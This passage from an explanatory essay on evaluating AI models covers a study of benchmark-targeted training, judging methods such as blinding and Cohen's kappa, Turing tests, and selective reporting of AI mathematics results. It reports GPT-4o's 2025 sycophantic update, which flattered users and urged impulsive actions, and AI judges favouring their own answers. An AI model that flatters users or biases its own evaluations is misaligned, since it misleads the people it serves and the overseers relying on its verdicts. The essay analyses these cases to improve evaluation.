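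The same caution applies to the fact that all 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which some people had taken as a sign of memorisation. No other combination was unanimous, but one perfect record among 48 combinations is not surprising. Overall, 81% of the bicycle drawings and 78% of the pelicans faced right, including 19 of the 21 herons on bicycles and 20 of the 21 pelicans on scooters. By the formula for perfect records, 21 out of 21 gives a lower bound of 87%, which is below the 90% that herons on bicycles reached.

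Castillo also looked for recurring objects, which might be a sign of a memorised scene. Every drawing of a flamingo on a boat included a sun, and 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves. Some objects also recurred in the drawings of pelicans on bicycles, but no more strikingly than in the other combinations.

### What the study rules out

The 95% confidence intervals averaged about ±0.6 judge points. The p-values for bicycles imply intervals of only about ±0.2, so the ±0.6 figure probably describes the effects for the famous scene, which rest on three drawings per model. With an interval of ±0.6, the study would detect a true advantage of one point about nine times in ten, but an advantage of 0.6 points only about half the time.

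The results therefore make it unlikely that any of the seven models had a very large advantage over the others on Willison's prompt, but they don't rule out smaller advantages. GLM-5.2's estimate of +0.35 is compatible with anything from no advantage to one of about 0.8 points.

Running the famous prompt nine more times per model would have added 63 drawings, for about $5 at the study's average cost. If drawings vary about equally across the grid, this would have narrowed the intervals to roughly ±0.4. Narrowing them much further would also have required more drawings of the other combinations, because the comparison depends on those too.

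Castillo points out that his method cannot detect training on SVG drawing in general, or on animals and vehicles in particular. Such training would raise a model's scores across the whole grid, so it would look the same as being good at drawing. He considers such broad training more plausible than training on one prompt.

The method also could not detect training on the famous prompt if all seven companies had done it to the same extent, a limitation he does not discuss. The regression would instead treat a pelican on a bicycle as easier to draw. The combination's low ranking of 42nd is some evidence against such training, but nobody knows where it would have ranked without any. Running the same 48 prompts on models from before October 2024 could help, although those models drew such crude pelicans that the judge might give nearly all the drawings low scores.

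The results also depend on GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings, and Castillo did not check whether it would give the same picture the same rating twice. He argues that a judge that favored one company's style would raise all of that company's scores together, which would not affect comparisons within that company's grid. This is right about a general preference, but random errors widen the intervals, and a judge that could not tell a good bicycle from a mediocre one would hide a real advantage.

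Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, called the study an "excellent piece of work" and his own benchmark "deeply unscientific". He had spot-checked other animals and vehicles at random, but far less thoroughly than Castillo. Answering the question for later models, such as GPT-6 Astra, would require running them on the same grid.

### What a good drawing says about wider ability

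Even if nobody has trained a model to draw the pelican, one that draws it well might be no better than its rivals at anything else. Willison's posts are the best record of how the drawings compare with other evidence, although he judges most of the drawings himself, usually from one run.

For about the first year, he found a surprising correlation between the quality of a model's pelicans and its general usefulness. But models were improving at most things over that period, so almost any task that newer models did better would have shown a similar correlation. Comparing models released at about the same time is a stricter test.

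The correlation between how well a model drew a pelican and how useful it was broke down on 16 April 2026, when Alibaba and Anthropic released models on the same day. Willison ran a 21 GB compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on his laptop, and it drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong. Opus 4.7 did not do much better when he tried again at maximum effort. He very much doubted that the Qwen model was more powerful or useful. By July he considered the correlation "mostly severed", because GLM-5.2 drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, and he did not think GLM-5.2 was in the same class as Fable 5.

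The drawings still sometimes agree with other evidence, particularly when the models come from one company. Among Google's small Gemma 4 models, the larger ones drew notably better pelicans. *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, September 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with three GPT-5.6 models at several levels of effort. Astra's pelican at the lowest effort level cost under ten cents and was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's at every level. This fits with Astra being OpenAI's newer and more expensive model.

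But the agreement is loose even within a model family. In November 2026, Willison ranked the pelicans of three Gemini 4 models with Carbon first, Neon second and Hydrogen third. In Google's comparison, Neon scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, while Carbon scored 60 and Hydrogen scored 54. Both rankings put Hydrogen last, but they reversed the other two, which were only a point apart on the index. The test also can't rank models when the prompt is far too hard for all of them. When Willison tried 21 compressed versions of a small IBM model, he found no relation between file size and quality, because all the pelicans were terrible.

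Willison thinks the most important ability of current models is using tools reliably as a conversation gets longer. The test's biggest limitation, in his view, is that it doesn't measure this at all, because the model produces the drawing in a single answer.

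## Judging the answers

A drawing, a story or a conversation has no answer key, so a person or an AI model has to judge how good it is, and anything that sways the judge affects the result. Willison judges most of the models' pelican drawings by eye, while Castillo had another AI model do the judging.

### The ELIZA effect

The ELIZA effect, the habit of seeing a mind behind fluent text, is named after a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords in what the user typed and turning the sentence into a question or a request to say more. It had no representation of what the words meant, yet some users confided in it, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed.

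Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* uses photographs of a smiling baby, monkey and robot to show how quickly people react this way. All three look happy, but the monkey's expression signals terror and a program controls the robot's face. She warns that this bias can mislead scientists too.

In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that LaMDA, an unreleased Google language model, was sentient. He had talked with it for months, and he published a transcript in which it described its feelings and a fear of being turned off. Google said its staff had reviewed his evidence and found that it did not support his claim, and dismissed him in July. In the transcript, Lemoine asked whether LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and it agreed. Language models tend to go along with the premise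 of a question, so he needed a control, such as asking just as warmly whether LaMDA wanted people to know that it was not sentient.

### Criteria first, names hidden

Knowing about the ELIZA effect does not prevent it, so an evaluator also needs a procedure that limits it. The first step is to write down what counts as a good answer before reading any answers.

Suppose the claim is that a model can find mistakes in proofs, and each prompt contains a proof with one false step. A rubric, which is a written list of criteria, could ask:

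1. Does the answer identify the false step?
2. Does it correctly explain why the step fails?
3. Does it offer a repair that works?
4. Does it leave the sound steps alone?

The evaluator also decides in advance how many of these criteria an answer must satisfy. An elegant answer that picks the wrong step then gets no credit for elegance. If the evaluator writes the criteria after reading the answers, the criteria will probably favour whatever the most likeable answers did.

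Few people can foresee every kind of answer, so it helps to try the rubric on a small batch first. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, classified how people in 178 exchanges tried to tell a human from a language model. They first tried four categories on 20 exchanges, and their disagreements led them to add a fifth.

The next step is to blind the judges by hiding which model wrote which answer. Someone else, or a short program, should label the answers with letters, shuffle them and remove any remark in which a model names itself. Otherwise judges may see what they expect of a famous model, and readers of the Mythos Preview card had no reason to doubt the misattributed Slack quote. Blinding is useful even when the evaluator is interested in only one model. Mixing that model's answers with some from an older model and some from people shows whether judges prefer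 that model's answers when they don't know who wrote them. Blinding is never perfect, because a judge who knows the models well may recognise their style.

Several people should then score the answers separately before discussing them. Preferably, none of them should have written the prompts or stand to gain from a good result.

### Measuring agreement between judges

The simplest measure is the share of answers on which two judges agree, but this can look high by chance. If both judges call most answers impressive, they will often agree even if neither has read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

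kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two judges read the same 100 answers, and each calls 70 of them impressive:

| | Second judge: impressive | Second judge: not impressive |
|---|---|---|
| **First judge: impressive** | 60 | 10 |
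| **First judge: not impressive** | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.80. If each had given the same share of "impressive" verdicts but at random, both would have said "impressive" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and "not impressive" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

The same 80% agreement would mean much less if each judge had called 90 answers impressive. The judges would then agree on 80 impressive answers and no unimpressive ones. Chance agreement would be 0.82, and kappa would be about −0.11.

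Segersven and Henttonen reported a kappa of 0.46 for their five categories, which they call moderate. They disagreed on 69 of the 178 exchanges and settled these by discussion. A low kappa usually means the criteria are vague or the answers are hard to judge. The evaluator should then rewrite the rubric and test it on new answers. A high kappa does not show that the judges are right, since two people subject to the same ELIZA effect will agree very well.

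### The vibe-testing study

Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 users about vibe-testing. The respondents most often tested models by trying tasks from their own work and comparing the outputs side by side, and 83% wanted tools to make this more structured. To study how people judge answers in public, the researchers also collected 40 comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Each had to name a model, describe at least one test and include a subjective judgment. The researchers used two AI models, which they say they chose by vibe-testing, to pick out the individual tests, and then checked the results.

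They picked the 40 comparisons for variety, so the collection cannot show how common any practice is. They used it to fill in the two parts of their definition, the inputs and the criteria. They list seven ways inputs vary, such as how much the prompt leaves out, and 11 aspects of judging, including correctness, clarity, tone and whether the answer feels human.

The experiment with imaginary users tested whether adapting the inputs and the criteria to the user changes the verdict. The researchers wrote four personas, from a beginner who wants clear explanations to an advanced developer who wants concise code, and gave each a set of weights for the criteria. Language models rewrote programming problems for each persona. If only one of two competing models solved a problem, that model won. Otherwise, the AI judges' preferences decided the winner.

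The table gives the first model's win rate on the original problems, followed by its win rate on the personalised ones.

| Models compared | Beginner | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B | 3% → 77% | 1% → 55% | 8% → 43% | 91% → 58% |
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o | 9% → 94% | 16% → 77% | 63% → 97% | 88% → 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro against Gemma 3 4B | 48% → 93% | 53% → 90% | 48% → 97% | 66% → 70% |
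| Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-14B | 54% → 54% | 62% → 67% | 53% → 62% | 38% → 54% |

Changing only the criteria reversed the result. On the same original problems, GPT-5.1 won 3% of its comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, when the judges used the beginner's criteria, and 91% when they used the advanced developer's. Itzhak and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's answers tended to be brief, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote like a tutor.

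Neutral rewording of the prompts mostly left the win rates unchanged, but adding one to three words, such as "simple" for the beginner, raised GPT-5.1's win rate from 3% to 16%.

### Preference and ability

These win rates are very weak evidence of which model is better at programming. In a further analysis, Itzhak and colleagues counted a comparison as a tie whenever both models had solved the problem. This made about 94% of the comparisons between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B on the original problems ties, for both the beginner and the advanced developer. The two models solved these easy problems at nearly the same rate, and the swing from 3% to 91% came from how they presented their solutions.

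Judges' preferences can be misleading evidence of a model's ability, because a judge may prefer a clear and friendly answer that is wrong. An evaluator should therefore score correctness separately, and make clear in the report that preferences reflect the judges as well as the model.

### AI models as judges

Using a language model as the judge makes it affordable to compare thousands of answers, as Itzhak and colleagues and Castillo did, but the model has its own biases. It may favour whichever answer comes first, so Itzhak and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders. When the two verdicts conflicted, they used the one given with more confidence. Counting the conflicts as ties instead hardly changed the results.

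A more serious problem was that a model may favour its own answers. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B both judged the contest between them. Without their votes, GPT-5.1's win rate on personalised problems fell from 58% to 40% for the advanced developer, which reversed the verdict, but only from 77% to 72% for the beginner. When a Qwen model rewrote the problems and GPT-5.1 was not a judge, GPT-5.1 won 40% of the personalised problems for the beginner, compared with 4% of the original ones. Personalisation still helped it a great deal, but the beginner would have preferred its rival either way. The finding that personalised prompts shift preferences therefore looks solid for this pair, but whether they reverse them depends on the set-up.

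The AI judges agreed with one another 78% of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa that also works for more than two judges) of 0.39. As a check against human judgment, six graduate students each compared 12 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them.

| Judges compared | Original problems | Personalised problems |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 94%, kappa 0.80 | 40%, kappa −0.17 |
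| A person and an AI model | 89%, kappa 0.78 | 50%, kappa −0.06 |
| Two AI models | 91%, kappa 0.81 | 100%, kappa 1.00 |

The figures for the original problems are encouraging, but probably too high for answers in general. The researchers had removed very long answers and pairs on which the AI judges disagreed too much, so the students saw easier cases. The students also agreed much less on individual criteria than on the overall winner. Across all the judges, agreement was lowest on whether an answer felt human, at 39% with a kappa of 0.05.

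On the personalised problems, people did not agree with one another, so there was no human standard for the AI judges to match. The study included only eight such items, and the 15 possible pairs of students had 24 shared judgments of them in total, fewer than two per pair and far too few for a meaningful kappa. Several students said they had skimmed the longest answers and found it hard to judge for a user whose preferences they did not share. The AI models agreed perfectly with one another on the same items, but this could come from a shared bias.

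Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that the shifts on personalised problems may partly reflect the AI judges' own preferences. Their experiment also covered only short programming tasks with a single answer, where tests can check whether the code works. Informal evaluators often use tasks whose answers are harder to check, and the judge's preferences would probably matter more for those tasks.

### When impressions caught what the tests missed

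Judges can also notice a real fault before anyone has a test for it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

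OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through. The company's offline evaluations, sets of test prompts that it runs before release, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI also has experts talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

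The experts had not explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy either. The company had to choose between the experts' unease and the favourable test results, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later said this was "the wrong call". Simon Willison wrote on his blog (2025) that he thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

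The A/B test measured what users preferred, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a new training signal for this version, and thinks this probably made it more agreeable. Users' approval therefore helped shape the model and was then treated as evidence that it was good.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It committed to blocking a release for bad behaviour based on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early testing phase for users who want to give feedback.

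This is a good reason to take experts' impressions seriously, but it is a single case that became known because the release went wrong. OpenAI does not report how many testers were uneasy, or how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they have doubts about most updates, the warning was weak evidence. It would have been sensible to ask the testers for examples of what seemed "slightly off" and turn them into a measurement. For instance, OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same bad business plan, presented once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compared how much more each version praised the plan when it was the user's.

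### Controlled Turing tests

The only result of a Turing test is the judge's impression of who is human. The recent studies control how judges form that impression by using random assignment, fixed time limits and comparisons with real people.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used a two-party design in which each participant talked for five minutes to either a person or a machine, then decided which it was. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and actual people 67%. The clearly higher rate for people shows that participants could tell them from GPT-4 to some extent, so the title overstates the result.

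In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used Turing's three-party game, with the judge talking to a person and a machine at the same time. A judge who cannot tell them apart will pick the machine as the person half the time, so 50% is the natural standard. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five-minute conversation and the 70% success rate for the judge, both often associated with Turing's test, come from a separate prediction he made about machines of around the year 2000.

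*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports the results of the main experiments, which involved 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and of a replication with 205 others that allowed 15 minutes. The "persona" was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

| System | Judges chose it as the human, 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
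|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | Not reported |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not reported |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | Not tested |

Judges would pick a perfect imitation as the human about 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, which means they saw a difference between it and people but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They tended to take typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal manner as signs of a human, and GPT-4.5 could show all of these when given a persona.

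### The Finnish test

All the 2026 participants above were in the United States and used English. Segersven and Henttonen ran a test in Finnish in May 2026, expecting judges to do better because models have seen less Finnish in training, especially colloquial Finnish. Thirty-six people took part, each acting in turn as a judge and as a human respondent. The judge sent a question to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2, saw both answers together, guessed which was the human's, and gave a reason. Each judge did this at least three times before giving a final verdict.

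Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, so it passed. This rule is lenient for a small study, because a significant difference is harder to find with fewer judges. They measured accuracy as the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones, which came to 0.03. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from their figures, runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. The results are therefore compatible with judges who are right 64% of the time and wrong 28% of the time.

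Judges in the study scored −0.35, well below chance, when they relied on language, such as slang, grammar or a missing comma. They scored 0.14 when they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, and 0.29 when they relied on known features of language models, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Half of the judges started with language. Those who used signs of a personal self at least once were less confident in their final verdicts, even though these signs had helped, so a judge's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

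### What passing shows

The results have not settled what the test measures. *Who are you?* lists older objections: it takes humans as the standard, it rewards deception, and it may not measure understanding. In an interview for UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen now says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He doubts that the traits that persuaded the judges are the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind.

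Segersven and Henttonen also reject it as a test of general intelligence, but they think critics who dismiss passing as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. In their view, the test shows whether a system can convince judges from a particular community that it is a member. They cite an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

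The table from the three-party test supports the view that passing does not measure general intelligence. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it received a persona, though its abilities were the same. GPT-4o can write programs and answer questions on almost any subject, and ELIZA can do neither, yet judges chose them as the human about equally often. Failing the test is weak evidence that a model lacks intelligence, because judges can recognize a model that is too formal or knows too much. Passing requires some abilities, such as keeping up a coherent conversation for 15 minutes, but an evaluator could test these more directly.

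Credit for the persona is also disputed. Bergen argued that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so, since they needed the researchers' instructions. In the Finnish test, the model wrote its own role instructions from the description given to the human players. That weakens Bergen's point for newer models, though the researchers still helped by telling the model to match the length of the person's answer, which removed one possible clue.

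The results also depend on the medium. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation. Listeners judged human speakers of English to be human 86.7% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the best artificial system and 25.9% for GPT-4o.

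## Reporting every attempt, not only the successes

Careful judging does little good if the evaluator publishes only the best answers. A model that succeeds in 10% of runs has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 runs. Readers who see only that success cannot tell the model from one that succeeds every time. Mathematics is a good field for studying this problem because experts can check the answers. Several large claims from 2025 and 2026 also looked different once outsiders learned what the announcements had left out.

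### The best of many attempts

If a model succeeds in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per run | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 83% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

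Selective reporting also lowers the likelihood ratio of a success. In an earlier invented example, a model with the ability answered correctly 90% of the time and a model without it 5% of the time, so one correct answer raised the evaluator's belief from 20% to about 82%. Suppose the evaluator instead runs the prompt 20 times and publishes any success. A model with the ability will almost certainly produce at least one correct answer, but a model without it will also do so 64% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 1.6, and a reader who knows about the other runs should raise the initial 20% belief only to about 28%.

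Unreported attempts can involve different prompts as well as repeated runs of the same one. An evaluator may try 20 puzzles and describe only the one that worked. Or thousands of people may each try one puzzle, and only those who get a striking answer post it. Nobody in the second case has concealed anything, but the public still sees mostly successes.

This argument weakens the evidence from some successes less than from others. A model is very unlikely to guess a long, correct proof of an open problem, so even one is good evidence that AI can produce such proofs. *About FrontierMath* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes results of this kind as an "existence proof". These results don't show how often the model succeeds, what that costs or how much people helped.

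The mathematician Terence Tao thinks most of the public evidence about AI in mathematics has this weakness. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) writes that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the human help, the computing cost and the overlap with earlier literature.

### Ten problems that already had solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a website that marks each one as open or solved.

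In October 2025, Mark Sellke of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had dealt with ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that the model had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both posts and Bloom's reply calling this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, "open" on Bloom's site means only that he does not know of a solution. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted the mistake.

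Finding those papers was useful because Bloom had missed them, but it was a mistake to describe a literature search as a discovery. Publishing GPT-5's answers, rather than just a count of the attempts, would have exposed the mistake, because anyone could have looked up the papers cited in them.

A month later, OpenAI researchers and outside scientists published a more careful account of the same model, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). Bubeck, who had led the "Sparks" report at Microsoft, was by then at OpenAI, as were six of his 13 co-authors. The paper presents case studies from mathematics, physics, astronomy, computer science, biology and materials science, and documents the exchanges between the scientists and GPT-5. It includes four new mathematical results that the human authors checked.

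This is much better evidence than a post on social media, because readers can see who contributed what. But in each case GPT-5 produced a new step in someone's research, and the collection presents the cases as examples of fruitful collaboration. The case studies would look the same whether twenty scientists had these successes in 25 attempts or in 2,500.

### First Proof

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set a test that made it harder to mistake finding an existing proof for producing one. *First Proof* (2026) poses ten questions from the mathematicians' own research, whose answers they had never published. They committed to their answers by posting them online in encrypted form, gave everyone a week to try the questions, and then released the solutions.

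The organisers also tried the questions on public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but expert reviewers found only two correct. Publishing only those two proofs would have given a very different impression of the models.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and published its attempts (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six had a high chance of being correct. Experts then found that one of the proofs OpenAI had been confident about was wrong, and the company revised its count to at least five (Digital Watch, *OpenAI model revises proof claim*).

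OpenAI published the bad attempts with the good ones, so outsiders could find the error and correct the count. It was harder to judge how much the researchers had contributed, because they sometimes asked the model to refine or clarify its reasoning, and passed material between it and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. Asking a model to clarify one step can reveal where its mistake is. Pachocki himself said that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

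The organisers had set no enforceable rules and graded nothing, and they called the first batch an informal experiment. For the second, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), they ran the systems themselves. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by university teams on ten new problems. Thirty experts refereed the 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, lists what the organisers released: the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the logs, the code and the costs. (*From Solvers to Research* (2026) also proposes a reporting checklist of its own.)

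Tao reports as the main result that at least one system produced a passing proof for seven of the ten problems, for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This is a best-of-many figure, since each problem had up to four chances. It is consistent with anywhere from seven to 28 passing proofs among the 39. The headline does little harm, because the published records show how many passed.

### Sixty-eight open problems and a fixed budget

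In September 2026, Epoch AI tested models on problems that nobody had solved. From the 652 problems then open on his site, Bloom picked 68 conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

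In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They designed a set of 68 problems to supply the denominator. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different software set-ups, and reported them separately. Over all attempts, including the official run, the model solved five of the 68 at least once:

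| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Most of the other conjectures had between two and five attempts each, 172 in total, and all of these failed.

A true statement about cost can mislead if it counts only the cheapest successes. The cheapest successful attempts at the five problems cost $1,586 in total, so a company could truthfully have announced that its model had settled five important conjectures, one dating from 1931, for under $1,600 of computing. But the full cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

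Five and two are both valid scores, but for different purposes. The full set of attempts is useful for judging whether GPT-6 Astra can ever solve such a problem, while the official run is useful for deciding whether to spend $300 on one attempt. If the model has a one in three chance of solving problem 548 on each attempt, a single attempt will fail two times out of three, but five attempts will include at least one success 87% of the time.

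Adamczewski and Bloom also report a mistake of their own. OpenAI had not published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so their software used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 had cost up to $572. They could recalculate every cost only because they had detailed records. They then removed problem 1 from the official score because solving it had cost $405. They admit the correction is imperfect, since the model was shown the wrong budget while it worked and might otherwise have paced itself differently.

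The 3% might also leave out correct arguments, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI disproof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The score also depends on who chose the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that attempted all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean collection and settled nine, or 2.5%. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 3%, because the collection included variants and parts of problems, and nobody had selected it for importance.

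By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had already announced a batch of mathematical results in August 2026, which *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls "a selection of ten results". In a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company said that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. The $2,000 figure may be accurate for the ten results, but it doesn't show what the whole effort cost, just as $1,586 for Epoch's five would not have.

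On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that this time OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had posed to the model (about 4,000), and that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

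Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the model's success rate. The true rate could be lower, because some of the results are only partial progress and some of the proofs may be wrong. It could also be higher, because the manuscripts are the ones OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the model may have solved other problems that the company thought too minor. An outsider would need the full list of problems to work out the rate.

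Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also reports that several mathematicians suspect the model itself generated some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. If so, the 4,000 questions might include many that the model was unusually well placed to answer. OpenAI did not respond when asked about this.

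Checking began immediately. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. In total, 17 of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn or revised within a day. This count is best treated as a minimum, because nobody can referee 700 research papers that quickly.

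Lean proofs were available for about 42% of the main results. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the results without a Lean proof. Readability is also a problem. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

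A Lean check establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the one in the paper, and that the result is new and worth having. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean code does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

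The same article describes a claim that outsiders cannot check. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another million-dollar problem. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Having experts read a proof before releasing it is reasonable, but until OpenAI releases this one, the announcement is evidence only of what the company believes.

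### Who did the work

Even when the number of attempts is known, a correct proof can mislead readers about the model's ability if the main idea came from the published literature, the people running the model, or unpublished work the model had access to.

The August results raised the first possibility. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result for any of the ten problems in at least a decade. Scientific American reported that experts who read the nearly 250-page paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without citing them properly. Building on earlier ideas is normal in mathematics, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may need only a small change to known methods. This doesn't make the results less true, but a reader who believes that nobody had made progress for ten years will overestimate how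 much the model added.

The Navier–Stokes solution led to a more serious dispute. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, as Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports. In ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, Buckmaster also raises the possibility that mathematicians who use OpenAI's models in their research unknowingly gave the company information that helped its model reach the solution first.

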